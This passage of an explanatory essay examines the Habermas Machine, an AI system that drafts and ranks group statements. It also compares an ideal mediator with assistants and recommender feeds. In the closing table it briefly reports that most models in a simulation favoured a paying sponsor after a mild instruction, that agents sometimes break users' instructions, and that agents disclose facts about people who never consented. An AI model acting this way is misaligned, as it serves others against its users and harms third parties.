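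Each participant writes an opinion. One language model drafts many possible group statements, and a second predicts how each participant would rank them. The system combines the predicted rankings using a fixed voting rule and shows the group the leading statements. The participants then rank these themselves and criticise the winner. The system revises the statement in response, and the group ranks the new versions. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

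The system therefore uses predictions to choose what to propose, as seemed acceptable for Ana's letter to Ben, and then asks people for their real answer. When the researchers removed parts of the system to see which mattered, they found that the simulated vote, which predicts and combines the rankings, contributed most to the group's support for the system's statements.

Combining rankings instead of scores makes exaggeration less useful. Suppose Ana scores statement A at 7 out of 10 and statement B at 6, while Ben and a third founder each give A 5 and B 6. B wins 18 points to 17. If Ana exaggerates and scores them 10 and 0, A wins 20 to 12. With rankings, B wins two votes to one, however strongly Ana claims to prefer A. With three or more options, though, voting rules can still reward some dishonest rankings.

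Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards. The first statements weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their size, but the revised ones gave minority opinions somewhat more than their proportional share. Whether that is a flaw depends on what the group considers fair, and the designers could change the voting rule to match.

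The comparison with human mediators covered only the writing of statements, which is a small part of professional mediation. Garcia Ayala, Wee and colleagues (2026), in *MedAIting with the Mediators*, interviewed 21 professionals, who also build trust, calm people down and speak to each side privately. Many of them judge success by whether the parties can talk civilly afterwards, even if they sign nothing. The Habermas Machine doesn't manage a live discussion, and a statement that everyone endorses might leave the parties as angry with each other as before.

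Professional mediators also sometimes break their rules, and one told the researchers that she does so "if it feels right". The ideal mediator can't do this. Its predictability protects participants from favouritism but could also stop it from responding sensibly to something its designers hadn't foreseen.

Neutrality is difficult even without a sponsor. Garcia Ayala and colleagues argue that an AI agent in a mediation must prioritize somebody's values, whether those of the mediator, the parties, the host institution or the paying client, and that any choice will conflict with at least one of them. The Habermas Machine's fixed voting rule makes part of this choice visible. The system's predictions of people's opinions are harder to inspect, and may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English or struggle to express their views. These people can still vote on statements and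 object to them, but the predictions help select those statements.

The machine also doesn't check whether the opinions it receives are true. It represents only the people in the group, much as the Pareto mediator protects only those who opt in.

### The ideal compared with today's mediators

| The ideal's assumption | Personal assistants | Recommender feeds | The Habermas Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
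| **Complete knowledge** | They may have a lot of data about a user, but their recommendations can change when the user asks again | They learn from clicks, which can differ from what people say they want | It knows only what participants write, and may predict some people's views less well |
| **Neutrality** | Most models in one simulation favoured a sponsor after a mild instruction; there is little evidence about hidden steering in real products | Platforms profit from attention, and ranking by engagement favoured angry political posts | Participants had no sponsor competing with them, but the designers chose the voting rule |
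| **Commitment to a stated rule** | Users usually can't see the operator's instructions, and agents sometimes break the user's | EU law requires platforms to explain their main ranking criteria, but users can't check each ranking | The voting rule is fixed, though the wording of the drafts is unpredictable |
| **Free refusal** | Users can reject advice, but often don't notice that it is steering them | Users may be able to switch the algorithm off, but its effects can last | Participants can criticise or reject a statement, and it doesn't bind them |
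| **No outsiders** | Agents disclose facts about people who never agreed to take part | Feeds can change how users feel about people outside their own political group | People outside the group have no vote, even if its decision affects them |
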